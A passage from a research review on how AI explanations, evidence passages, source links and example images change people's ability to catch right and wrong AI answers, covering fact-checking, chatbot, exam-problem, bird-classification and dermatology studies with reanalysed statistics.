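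Explanations mostly changed how readily people accepted answers, and had less effect on how well they told right answers from wrong ones. The rates give a d' of 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for passages and 1.8 for explanations. People with explanations accepted nearly everything, while people with passages were somewhat too strict and rejected about one right answer in six. By the break-even formula, explanations lead to more accurate judgments than passages if more than about 74% of the answers are right. If people had judged only the AI's original answers, which were all right, those with explanations would have made the fewest mistakes. But this advantage is of little use in fact-checking, where the purpose is to catch the few wrong answers.

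Participants also had good reason to trust the explanations. They were told that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. The researchers had actually asked the language model to justify every answer, right or wrong, although its explanations sometimes contradicted wrong answers. People who saw an explanation could not open the article to check it. The 40% therefore applies when people believe they are reading an independent check and have nothing to compare it with.

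The explanations also raised trust in the AI that had produced the answers, from 4.1 on a seven-point scale with the full article to 5.4 with the explanations. People did not rate the explanations themselves as more trustworthy than the passages or the article.

### Reasons with the evidence beside them

Si and colleagues found no sign that people given both the AI's explanation and the evidence passages were faster, or better at catching the AI's mistakes, than people given only the passages. Participants with both took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than those with the passages alone, so they evidently read some of the passages. When the explanation was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people with only the passages, though the difference was not statistically significant in groups of 16.

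In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. Their 208 participants saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents they could click to open. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the comparison group saw neither. For each claim, people chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

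| | Verdict and certainty only | With reasons for the verdict | With reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a right verdict | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. Seeing the reasons for a verdict may have made people slightly more likely to accept it, by 3 or 4 points whether the verdict was right or wrong, and d' was about 0.98 with or without the reasons. An experiment of this size could miss a shift that small, so the result is stronger evidence against a large increase in overreliance than against a modest one.

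Participants used the evidence much more than people do in most studies of chatbots. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Source links in chatbot answers, covered in the next section, take people to another page and get far fewer clicks. Explanations replaced some of this reading. In the comparison group, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who read an explanation, but people who opened fewer documents did not accept many more wrong verdicts. Some participants said that mismatches between an explanation and the documents helped them understand the AI's reasoning, and one had sometimes spotted errors in its logic by reading the explanations.

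The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Everyone in Warren and colleagues' study saw a verdict, so the comparison shows that reasons add very little once people have both a verdict and the evidence. Si and colleagues compared passages alone with passages plus an explanation that contained the verdict. Any harm in their study could have come from the verdict, which all three of Warren and colleagues' groups saw. The amount of reading also differed. Si and colleagues' participants had ten paragraphs to read for a single claim, nearly 1,900 words, which makes it tempting to rely on the explanation instead.

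### Good evidence, wrong verdict

An AI that checks facts may search for the wrong thing, overlook the important passage, misread a passage it has found, or draw the wrong conclusion from one it has read correctly. If it makes a mistake after finding the right passage, its reasoning and verdict will reflect the mistake, but a person who reads the passage can still reach the right answer.

Si and colleagues' data include a clear case in which ChatGPT gave the right facts but the wrong verdict. The claim, which was true, was that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge and politician, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then reported that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. Someone who saw those two facts without the verdict would almost certainly have judged the claim true.

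When people who saw only an explanation correctly rejected it, they cited such a contradiction within it in 41% of cases. People who also had the passages relied on them in 64% of their correct rejections. Evidence thus lets people catch an error even when the AI's reasoning is consistent, as a stronger model's reasoning usually will be.

Separating evidence from verdict should help most with the doubtful sentences in Jain and colleagues' study. The AI had low confidence in these, meaning that it reached one verdict in slightly more than half of its runs and the opposite verdict in the rest. The displays with reasoning still presented a finished argument for one verdict, whereas the evidence display left the question open and saved people the work of searching. Irons and colleagues draw the same distinction from older research on automation, in which machines that gather information tend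 to help people, while machines that also recommend a decision make people less likely to notice mistakes.

### When selected evidence misleads

A person or a system still has to choose the passages, and readers can't easily tell what the selection leaves out. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten paragraphs lacked at least one necessary sentence for 18.5% of the claims. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 80.4% of the time when the paragraphs were complete and 67.6% when they were not, and people's accuracy fell too. One false claim was that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. ChatGPT listed nine tours from the passages and correctly concluded that they did not support the claim, but the passages couldn't show whether the claim was false or two more tours were described elsewhere. One participant reported finding only a couple of tours and judged the claim true.

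People may respond to such gaps by rejecting too many answers. Irons and colleagues suggest this may be why participants with three passages rejected so many correct answers, especially when an answer was a list or a summary and the relevant facts were scattered across the article. For those answers, participants with the full article were also somewhat more accurate than those with passages, but the difference was not significant after correction (p = .08). Three paragraphs may not be enough to check what a study's authors recommended, though they are enough to check where it took place.

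Genuine evidence can also be one-sided. Suppose that one trial of a food supplement found a benefit and four larger trials found none. An AI that wrongly concludes that the supplement works could quote the first trial exactly, and readers couldn't tell from the quote that the other four existed. The participants in Jain and colleagues' study saw quotes from a run that had reached the AI's majority verdict, so the quotes may have been somewhat one-sided when the verdict was wrong. Any slant did no detectable harm, perhaps because the researchers had trained the AI to look for contradicting as well as supporting information, and because participants could open the links and run their own searches.

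Without such a search, readers rely on weaker clues. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources from their documents, and participants tried to judge reliability from the format, the language and, most often, whether the text contained statistics. A carefully chosen statistic would easily make a document seem reliable to them. None of these experiments used evidence selected to mislead people, so the good results for evidence without a verdict apply to systems designed to find evidence on both sides.

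## Chatbot answers, with sources and contradictions

Most people in the fact-checking experiments had evidence in front of them, but chatbot users usually get an answer with a paragraph of reasons, sometimes followed by links they may not open. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed how people responded to such answers, then tested the separate effects of the reasons and the links.

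### Sixteen people using ChatGPT

In the first study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with it in nine. (In the last case it gave no answer at first.)

Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT for sources or telling it that it was wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, so the follow-up prompts more often made people surer of their existing answer than changed it.

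When people answered correctly even though ChatGPT was wrong, they had often checked a source or noticed a contradiction. One participant had to work out whether Tesla had presented its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car first to 2008 and then to 2006, so the participant asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. Over both attempts, people answered correctly 11 times after a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment with the older GPT-3.5, people who got the model to contradict itself also generally lost confidence in its answer.

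### Explanations and sources, separately and together

For the controlled experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 adults in the United States and showed them answers from an invented AI called Theta. The 12 yes-or-no and either-or questions came from two children's books of surprising facts. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered each question correctly, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible than the right one.

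ChatGPT wrote two explanations for every question, one for the right answer and one for the wrong one. Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models, supplied three links for each answer. Each participant answered eight questions, one for each combination of Theta being right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources. Theta was therefore right half the time, but participants didn't know this and got no feedback. They could open the links but not run their own searches.

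| Accuracy of people who saw | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

People who saw only the answer followed 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. Their d' was about −0.33, so they were worse than chance at telling the two apart. This result comes from the choice of questions and is little evidence of how people use chatbots on ordinary ones.

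Without sources, an explanation raised accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The evidence is good for right answers (p < .001) but less certain for wrong ones. The significant result they report shows that the effect on accuracy differed between right and wrong answers, which could be true even if explanations had no effect when Theta was wrong. Judging from their published coefficients, the 4.6-point drop alone has a p-value of roughly .1. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d', rose slightly with explanations, to about −0.17.

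Explanations had a clearer effect on how people felt about wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, explanations raised confidence from 4.55 to 5.26 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong. Participants could write a follow-up question, although they never saw a reply. Without an explanation or sources, they did so for 71.4% of right answers and 65.3% of wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28%. In the think-aloud study, further questions had exposed some of ChatGPT's contradictions, so people who feel satisfied by an explanation may stop asking questions when another one would help.

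### What the links did

Sources alone raised accuracy by 6 points when Theta was right and 10 points when it was wrong. Their effect on agreement differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = .002), so people did get better at telling the two apart, with d' rising from −0.33 to about 0.15. Sources also made people less likely to write a follow-up question, but the drop was much smaller when Theta was wrong (47.1% still wrote one) than when it was right (34.4%).

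Adding an explanation to the sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong, undoing most of the sources' benefit on wrong answers. Given these effects, adding an explanation improves overall accuracy only if Theta is right more than about 57% of the time.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link, 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance, and the rest did so sometimes. Overall, participants opened at least one source in 26% of the cases where they had any.

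| | No sources shown | Sources shown, none opened | At least one opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when Theta was right | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy when Theta was wrong | 19.5% | 24.2% | 37.0% |

When Theta was wrong, sources raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average across answers with and without explanations. Roughly 4.4 of those points came from the quarter of cases in which people opened a link, and the other 3.5 from cases in which they didn't. Those 3.5 points may be due to chance, or the web addresses alone may have given people useful information. Comparing people who clicked with people who didn't is hard to interpret, because more careful people may both click more and answer better. People who opened a source still followed the wrong answer 63% of the time.

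All the links worked, and the pages tended to be accurate, even when the researchers had asked Perplexity to justify a wrong answer. Someone who opened a link therefore had a good chance of finding the fact that contradicted Theta. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or invented sources might instead make an answer look trustworthy to the many people who never check them.

The benefit extends beyond general knowledge to claims about data. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people assessed a chatbot's claims about a dataset, with citations that showed the steps and results of the analysis behind each claim. Compared with no explanation, the citations raised belief in correct claims and lowered belief in incorrect ones.

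### Explanations that contradict themselves

Theta wrongly answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which means Brazil has roughly half. A reader can find this error by dividing the two numbers, without any outside knowledge. Most explanations can't be checked this way, because a false statement that is consistent with the rest of the explanation looks the same as a true one to a reader who doesn't know the subject.

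Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. ChatGPT had produced the contradictions on its own, and Kim and colleagues had planned in advance to analyse them.

| Explanation of a wrong answer | People followed the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Consistent | 83.3% |
| Contradicts itself | 69.7% |

People followed wrong answers significantly less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent (p = .002), but they still followed about seven in ten, only slightly fewer than with no explanation. They also rated contradictory explanations almost as high as consistent ones for how well they justified the answer (5.13 compared with 5.59 out of 7), which suggests that many readers didn't notice the contradictions.

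The contradictions occurred in three questions, about Brazil, whether lungs or skin contain more water, and mammals that lay eggs. People may have found the wrong answers to these questions less believable even without the contradictions. A cleaner test would show the same explanation to some people with the contradiction and to others without it.

None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how contradictions affect reliance on right answers. A model can give a right answer but contradict itself in explaining it, and a reader who treats every contradiction as a sign of a wrong answer would then reject some right ones. The usefulness of this cue depends on how much more often contradictions accompany wrong answers than right ones.

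*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) provides some evidence that flaws in explanations accompany errors in predictions. It used simple text classifiers, whose workings are visible, to identify which words in a text supported a language model's prediction and which counted against it. When the prediction was wrong, the model's explanation mentioned more of the words that counted against it. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether readers would notice.

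Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them for readers. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* describes such highlighting as part of what Kim and colleagues tested, but their paper only proposes it.

### Exam problems that people can't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that participants would struggle to check themselves. They took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges and recruited people who had finished secondary school. Each person judged whether each of eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was correct. Four of the answers were correct, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

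There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- the reasoning trace, meaning the long working that R1 had generated before answering;
- a summary of that trace, written by another model;
- a case for the answer, which a third model wrote afterwards;
- a case for the answer and a case against it.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is different from overreliance.

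| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers detected | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 43.6% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% | 43.9% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

They conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces persuade people whether the answer is right or wrong. Their figures fit this poorly. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left detection of wrong ones unchanged. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') was about 0.16 with the answer alone, 0.57 with a trace and 0.54 with the two-sided explanation. Only the one-sided case for the answer shows the familiar pattern, with more right answers accepted and slightly fewer wrong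 ones detected. Each group made only about 100 judgments on wrong answers, so differences in detection of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance, and the experiment can't rank the formats.

### Why "helpful" explanations went with missed errors

After each judgment, people said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages are detailed enough to calculate how many wrong answers people detected in each case.

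| | Rated helpful | Wrong answers detected when rated helpful | When not rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 57% | 8 of 51 | 38 of 49 |
| Summary of the trace | 64% | 18 of 62 | 31 of 38 |
| Case for the answer | 83% | 33 of 82 | 9 of 18 |
| Case for and against | 72% | 36 of 66 | 15 of 30 |

People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful, and 36% of the time when they didn't. But their ratings had little to do with whether the answer was right. Of the traces people found helpful, 45% led to a wrong answer, compared with 56% of the others. So "helpful" mostly meant that the working had seemed to make sense. Palod and colleagues suspect that a trace is convincing because it resembles an expert working through a problem.

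The order of the questions probably exaggerates the contrast. People rated the text after judging the answer, and someone who has just decided an answer is wrong is unlikely to call the reasoning behind it helpful. The link disappeared for two-sided explanations, presumably because a reader could reject the answer and still find the case against it helpful.

The ratings were also a poor guide to how the texts had been produced. People most often said that the one-sided case showed how the model had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They were least likely to say this of the trace, the only text R1 had produced on the way to the answer.

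### A score for error verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a direct measure of error verifiability, which is whether the reasons a model gives help people judge its answers. Raters judge whether each answer is correct, first without the reasons and then with them. The answers are divided into four groups by whether the answer is right or wrong and whether the first judgment was correct or mistaken. The balanced score is the share of answers judged correctly with the reasons visible, averaged over the four groups.

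In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right.

| The answer is | First judgment, without reasons | Answers | Judged correctly with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted (correct) | 80 | 76 (95%) |
| Right | Rejected (mistaken) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Wrong | Rejected (correct) | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| Wrong | Accepted (mistaken) | 5 | 1 (20%) |

balanced score = (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.20) / 4 ≈ 0.64

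With the reasons, the rater judges 88 of the 100 answers correctly instead of 85, but catches four of the ten errors instead of five. The reasons look useful if all answers count equally. The balanced score gives the ten wrong answers as much total weight as the 90 right ones. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, and so does one who ignores the reasons and repeats the first judgment.

Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as raters because collecting thousands of human judgments would have cost too much. They compared the models' ratings with those of 19 university students on 40 mathematics answers. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.5 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without reasons and 80.9% with them. The scores below therefore measure what small models can detect, which is only a rough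 substitute for what people can detect.

Rewriting the explanations in numbered steps, in a more professional style or in simpler words did not reliably raise the score. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, all three styles lowered the score for every model. Making only the least confident explanations sound uncertain did no better than doing so for all of them, because the models' confidence often didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

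Two methods worked, and both added information. For mathematics, a model compared its answer with several alternative answers and rewrote the reasons to point out where the answers conflicted. This raised the balanced score by 0.02 to 0.08, mainly by exposing wrong answers, but did not reliably help on factual questions. For those, having a stronger model check every claim and mark the false or uncertain ones in the text raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

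The second method has the same weakness as the blue line in the maze studies, because a model good enough to mark the false claims could correct the answer instead.

### When the flaws disappear

Readers notice some errors because the explanation looks wrong. A model that writes more smoothly, without making fewer errors, removes that cue and leaves the errors in place. The number that get past the reader depends on both:

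undetected errors = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that the reader misses

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people followed 80% of the wrong answers that came with an explanation. If none of those explanations had contradicted themselves, and people had responded to them all as they did to the consistent ones, they would have followed 83%. Reducing the model's errors by about 4% would have offset that increase. Removing the contradictions would have had little effect because they were rare and readers missed many of them.

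Zhu and colleagues found bigger changes when they followed Tulu 3.1, a small open model, through preference training, which teaches a model to produce responses that evaluators prefer. Its accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose from 66% to 82%. But of the wrong answers that raters accepted when shown no reasons, the share they caught when shown reasons fell from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues think the training made the reasons for wrong answers more convincing. The remaining errors may also have been subtler, and so harder to spot however the reasons were written. On a test of general knowledge, the share caught hardly changed.

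Even so, fewer errors probably went undetected, because the model made half as many mistakes. If the two groups of wrong answers were equally large, undetected errors fell from about 70 to 51 per thousand answers.

Switching to a stronger model reduced undetected errors much less. The finished version of Tulu got 11.8% of the arithmetic problems wrong, and DeepSeek-V3 got 4.1% wrong, about a third as many. On the same assumption, raters who saw the reasons caught 64% of Tulu's errors but only 17% of DeepSeek-V3's, so undetected errors fell by a fifth, from about 43 to 34 per thousand problems. DeepSeek-V3 made only about eight errors on the 200 problems, far too few for a precise estimate.

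## Bird photographs, where people compare possible answers

Someone judging an AI's identification of a bird can check it against the photograph, while readers of a chatbot's explanation often have nothing to check it against. An explanation can also supply pictures of other birds for comparison. But closely related species can look almost identical to anyone who isn't a birdwatcher.

### Accepting or rejecting a species name

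In the two main experiments, participants saw a photograph and the species name an AI had given it, and said whether the name was right. The photographs came from CUB-200, a public collection of nearly 12,000 pictures of 200 bird species. Participants didn't have to name the right species, so these experiments measure only error detection.

The explanations were all example-based:

- **Nearest neighbours** are the photographs in the AI's training data that look most like the new one to the AI. Participants saw only those from the species it had named.
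- **Matching parts** are similar examples with boxes that link areas of the new photograph to the areas the AI matched them with, such as one bird's head to another's.
- **Several likely species** means one example from each of the AI's top candidates.

### Boxes around the matching parts

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two classifiers, CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr, that compare parts of images. Both start with the 50 training photographs that most resemble the new one as a whole. CHM-Corr divides the new photograph into 49 squares and, for each square, looks for the corresponding area in each of the 50. It then ranks the 50 again by their five best-matching pairs of areas and predicts the most common species among the top 20. The boxes in its explanations therefore show comparisons that affected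 the prediction. EMD-Corr finds the matches differently.

About 60 people recruited online saw each display, and each person judged 30 photographs. The researchers drew equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions. Everyone saw a confidence score. Just before each bird, they also saw six photographs of the species the AI had named, so even the prediction-only group knew roughly what to look for. The researchers repeated the experiment with ImageNet, a general collection of photographs of objects and animals.

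Some of the rates below come from the published accuracy and acceptance figures, on the assumption that half of the predictions were wrong.

| | Birds: right names accepted | Birds: wrong names rejected | General images: right names accepted | General images: wrong names rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 90% | 41% | 92% | 71% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96% | 33% | 95% | 56% |
| CHM-Corr, with boxes | 86% | 53% | 95% | 60% |
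| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 93% | 39% | 97% | 59% |
| EMD-Corr, with boxes | 85% | 50% | 94% | 64% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 93% | 35% | 95% | 60% |

On birds, people who saw nearest neighbours rejected the fewest wrong names. The AI picks these examples because they resemble the new photograph, so they look convincing whether or not the name is right. Two of the classifiers mistook one phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the phoebe's nearest neighbours accepted the wrong name, while all three who saw matching parts rejected it.

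Showing people matching parts with CHM-Corr raised their overall accuracy on birds to 69.7%, significantly higher than the 65.5% they reached with predictions only. They caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct names. By the break-even formula, the display is better than predictions alone only when the AI is right less than about 76% of the time, but these classifiers were right on 83% to 86% of the full set of test birds.

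People were about equally good at telling right names from wrong ones whether the boxes were shown or hidden. With CHM-Corr, d' was about 1.17 in both groups. With EMD-Corr, it was 1.04 with the boxes and 1.09 without them. The boxes apparently just made people less willing to accept the AI's names. That still raised accuracy, because people had been accepting most names from an AI that was wrong half the time.

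Nguyen and colleagues (2022) suggest two reasons why people rejected more names. The examples were more varied than ordinary nearest neighbours, and some boxes fell on background or other uninformative areas, which may have made people doubt the AI. The second reason fits the figures better, since people who saw the examples without boxes rejected far fewer wrong names. (The section on radiology covers a bird experiment in which the researchers made explanations wrong on purpose.)

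### No benefit on general images

The explanations did not give the same benefit on general images. People who saw only predictions were right 81.6% of the time, more than any group with explanations. They also rejected 71% of wrong predictions, compared with 60% to 64% for people who saw matching parts. Most people can recognise a common object such as a tow truck without help, so they had less to gain from seeing examples.

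On general images, people rejected wrong predictions less often when they saw examples without boxes. The rate fell by 11 or 12 points, and adding boxes raised it again by only 1 to 4. On birds, examples without boxes lowered the rate by 2 to 6 points, and adding boxes raised it by about 15. People could tell correct predictions from wrong ones on general images about equally well with predictions alone (a d' of 1.96) and with matching parts (1.87 to 1.89), so most of the change was again in their threshold for accepting a prediction, which this time fell.

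For both birds and general images, comparisons with the prediction-only group are less reliable than they look, because that group saw predictions from a different classifier, which made different mistakes on a different set of photographs. The researchers acknowledge that this could have affected people's accuracy. If that classifier's mistakes on general images were easier to spot, explanations may have done less harm than the table suggests.

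### One example from each likely species

Five photographs of Caspian terns make "Caspian tern" look like a good answer for many terns, and a person who doesn't know how similar other terns are has no reason to doubt it. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, therefore tried showing one photograph from each of the AI's five most likely species instead. This is a visual version of the two-sided arguments in the fact-checking section.

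The 60 participants were volunteers from the researchers' institution. Thirty-three saw five examples of the AI's top predicted species, and 27 saw one example of each of its top five. Each participant judged 30 birds, drawn at random from 300 that the AI had named correctly and 300 that it had named incorrectly.

| | Top species only | Several likely species |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly when the AI was right | 90.99% | 79.78% |
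| Judged correctly when the AI was wrong | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Judged correctly overall | 54.55% | 64.58% |

When shown several species, people caught the AI's errors more than twice as often, but they also rejected about one correct name in five instead of one in eleven. The gain was 27.03 points when the AI was wrong, and the loss was 11.21 points when it was right. By the break-even formula, showing several species gives better results only when the AI's accuracy is below 27.03 / (27.03 + 11.21), or about 71%.

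The AI was right half the time in the experiment, far below that point, but 88.6% of the time on the full set of test photographs. If people behaved the same way on the full set, they would judge about 83% of the AI's names correctly when shown examples of the top species and 76% when shown examples of several. Someone who accepted every name without looking would do better than either group, at 88.6%.

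The 10-point advantage in the table is also partly due to chance. The group that saw only the top species got more wrong predictions than right ones (525 and 465), and people with this display did badly when the prediction was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, the advantage would have been about 8 points.

Showing examples from several species may also have improved discrimination, since d' rose from about 0.58 to 0.82. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the change in threshold, with a p-value of about .08 in a rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent. The experiment had no prediction-only group, so we can't tell whether examples from several species are better than no examples, or only better than misleading ones.

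### Catching errors without rejecting more right answers

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tested a way of choosing examples that improved error detection with no apparent drawback. In the experiment, 98 native English speakers judged an AI's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Half of the 36 readings were wrong. One group saw the three nearest neighbours of each digit. The other saw three examples typical of the digit the AI had named, even if they looked less like the digit being read.

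To find typical examples, the method builds a standard image of each digit from the median value of each pixel across the training data. It then picks the examples closest to that image in the areas that matter most for recognising the digit. A misread digit stands out beside typical examples, but its nearest neighbours tend to share whatever oddity led to the error.

People rated how far they agreed with each reading on a five-point scale. Those who saw typical examples gave wrong readings an average of 2.49, compared with 2.83 for those who saw nearest neighbours. The two groups rated right readings almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. The effect of the examples differed significantly between right and wrong readings (p = .003), so people became better at telling them apart. Digits suit this method because they are all written in much the same position, but a median image of birds in different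 poses would probably be a blur.

The AI can also list the features it has detected, which people can check against the photograph. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) showed 342 people photographs of two sparrow species, some with a list of six features such as a striped chest or a white throat. One group could correct the list and watch the prediction change. Because there were only two species, people who realized a prediction was wrong also knew the right answer.

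In a companion study with fraudulent and legitimate emails, a list of features raised people's accuracy from 55% to 68% when the AI was wrong (p = .047). Overall accuracy rose from 81% to 83%, so accuracy when the AI was right can hardly have changed. Bogani and colleagues conclude from the two studies that such lists improve accuracy only when a task seems difficult, the features are easy to identify and people actively try out changes. The bird task meets the first two conditions better than the email task, because the sparrows are unfamiliar and a striped chest is easier to identify than an "operational tone".

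### Predicting what the AI will say

Some experiments ask people to predict the AI's answer instead of judging it. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, showed 87 people 89 everyday photographs, each with two labels, one of which was correct. If the AI had labeled the photograph wrongly, the other label was its answer. If the AI had been right, the other was a label it could easily have confused with the correct one. People had to say which label the AI had chosen, and about half also saw a heat map.

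The AI was right on only 30 of the photographs. Without heat maps, people expected it to be right in 73% of trials. The researchers' statistical model implies these rates of correct predictions about the AI:

| | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 86% | 83% |
| When the AI was wrong | 33% | 47% |

Heat maps improved people's predictions when the AI was wrong (p < .0001) but not when it was right. With the maps, people expected an error 14 percentage points more often when there was one and 3 points more often when there wasn't, so they hadn't just become more pessimistic about the AI. Even with the maps, they predicted its errors slightly less accurately than a coin toss would have.

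Yang and colleagues explain this by belief projection, an idea some of them had proposed in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021). People first assume that the AI sees what they see. If a photograph obviously shows a quill, they expect the AI to answer "quill". They then compare the heat map with the areas they would have marked to justify each label, and change their minds if the two don't match. Mismatches are more common when the AI is wrong. But when the AI is right for a strange reason, people can wrongly conclude from the heat map that it has made a mistake.

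The theory puts this into Bayes' rule, which combines what a person believed beforehand with new evidence:

P(label given heat map) ∝ P(label beforehand) × e^(−λ(1 − s))

Here s measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similar the heat map is to the one the person would have drawn for that label, and λ sets how much weight mismatches get.

In an invented example, a photograph shows a dog with a frisbee. Before seeing the heat map, people think there is an 80% chance that the AI will answer "dog" and a 20% chance that it will answer "frisbee". The heat map covers the frisbee, so it has a similarity of 0.3 to the map they would draw for "dog" and 0.9 to the map they would draw for "frisbee". With λ set at 4, the products are about 0.05 for "dog" and 0.13 for "frisbee", and people's estimate of the chance of "frisbee" rises from 20% to 73%.

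To test the theory, the researchers asked other people to outline the areas that mattered for each label, and used the control group's answers as the beliefs people held beforehand. The theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers after seeing the heat maps (0.86). This correlation overstates the theory's success, because the control group's answers to the same photographs already supply much of the prediction. In a harder test, adding the heat maps to those prior beliefs predicted people's answers better than the beliefs alone, by a small but significant margin (p = .006).

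Belief projection requires people to have their own answer. Someone who can't tell one tern from another has no firm expectation of what the AI will predict and doesn't know which part of the bird it should have used. The theory therefore fits everyday photographs better than photographs of rare birds.

### Expecting an error without correcting it

Predicting an AI's mistake is useful to someone who is testing the system or deciding when to use it, but it doesn't necessarily improve that person's own answers. Someone who can see that a photograph shows a quill will answer "quill" whatever the AI predicts, so a heat map that reveals the AI's mistake doesn't change their answer. And a person who doubts that a bird is a Caspian tern may not know what else it could be.

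Explanations can improve people's predictions about the AI while making their own answers worse. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people whether photographs were about baseball and what an AI would say. In the last of three rounds, people who saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours predicted the AI's answer correctly 14.3 times out of 20, compared with 12.8 for people who saw only the photograph, but anyone who always expected the AI to be right would have scored 14. The people who saw neighbours also classified fewer photographs correctly themselves, 93% compared with about 98% in the other group. The researchers had chosen many photographs whose neighbours belonged to the other category, and seeing those neighbours seems to have changed what people thought the photographs showed.

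In the bird experiments, too, people could notice an error without fixing it. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) also calculated the accuracy of a team in which the AI handled the photographs it was confident about and people judged its answers on the rest. The team was about 2 points more accurate than the AI alone on general images and no more accurate on birds. But the calculation counts every correct rejection of the AI's answer as a right answer, even though nobody has identified the bird.

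Showing people several likely species could help them find the right one after they reject a wrong name. When an ordinary version of the bird classifier in *PCNN* named the wrong species, the right one was among its top five about 82% of the time. People in the experiment rejected 49% of wrong names. If the 82% figure also held there, and everyone who rejected a name then picked one of the other four species, they would have corrected about 10% of the AI's errors by guessing, or about 40% if they always recognised the right bird when it was shown. Participants were only asked for a yes or a no, so we don't know where in that range they would have ended up.

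## Skin disease, where lay people and doctors responded differently

Most people in the bird experiments knew little about birds, and someone with more training might notice mistakes in an explanation that a beginner would miss. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this by showing photographs of skin conditions to 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. With written reasons from a language model, lay people's accuracy rose the most when the AI was right and fell the most when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong.

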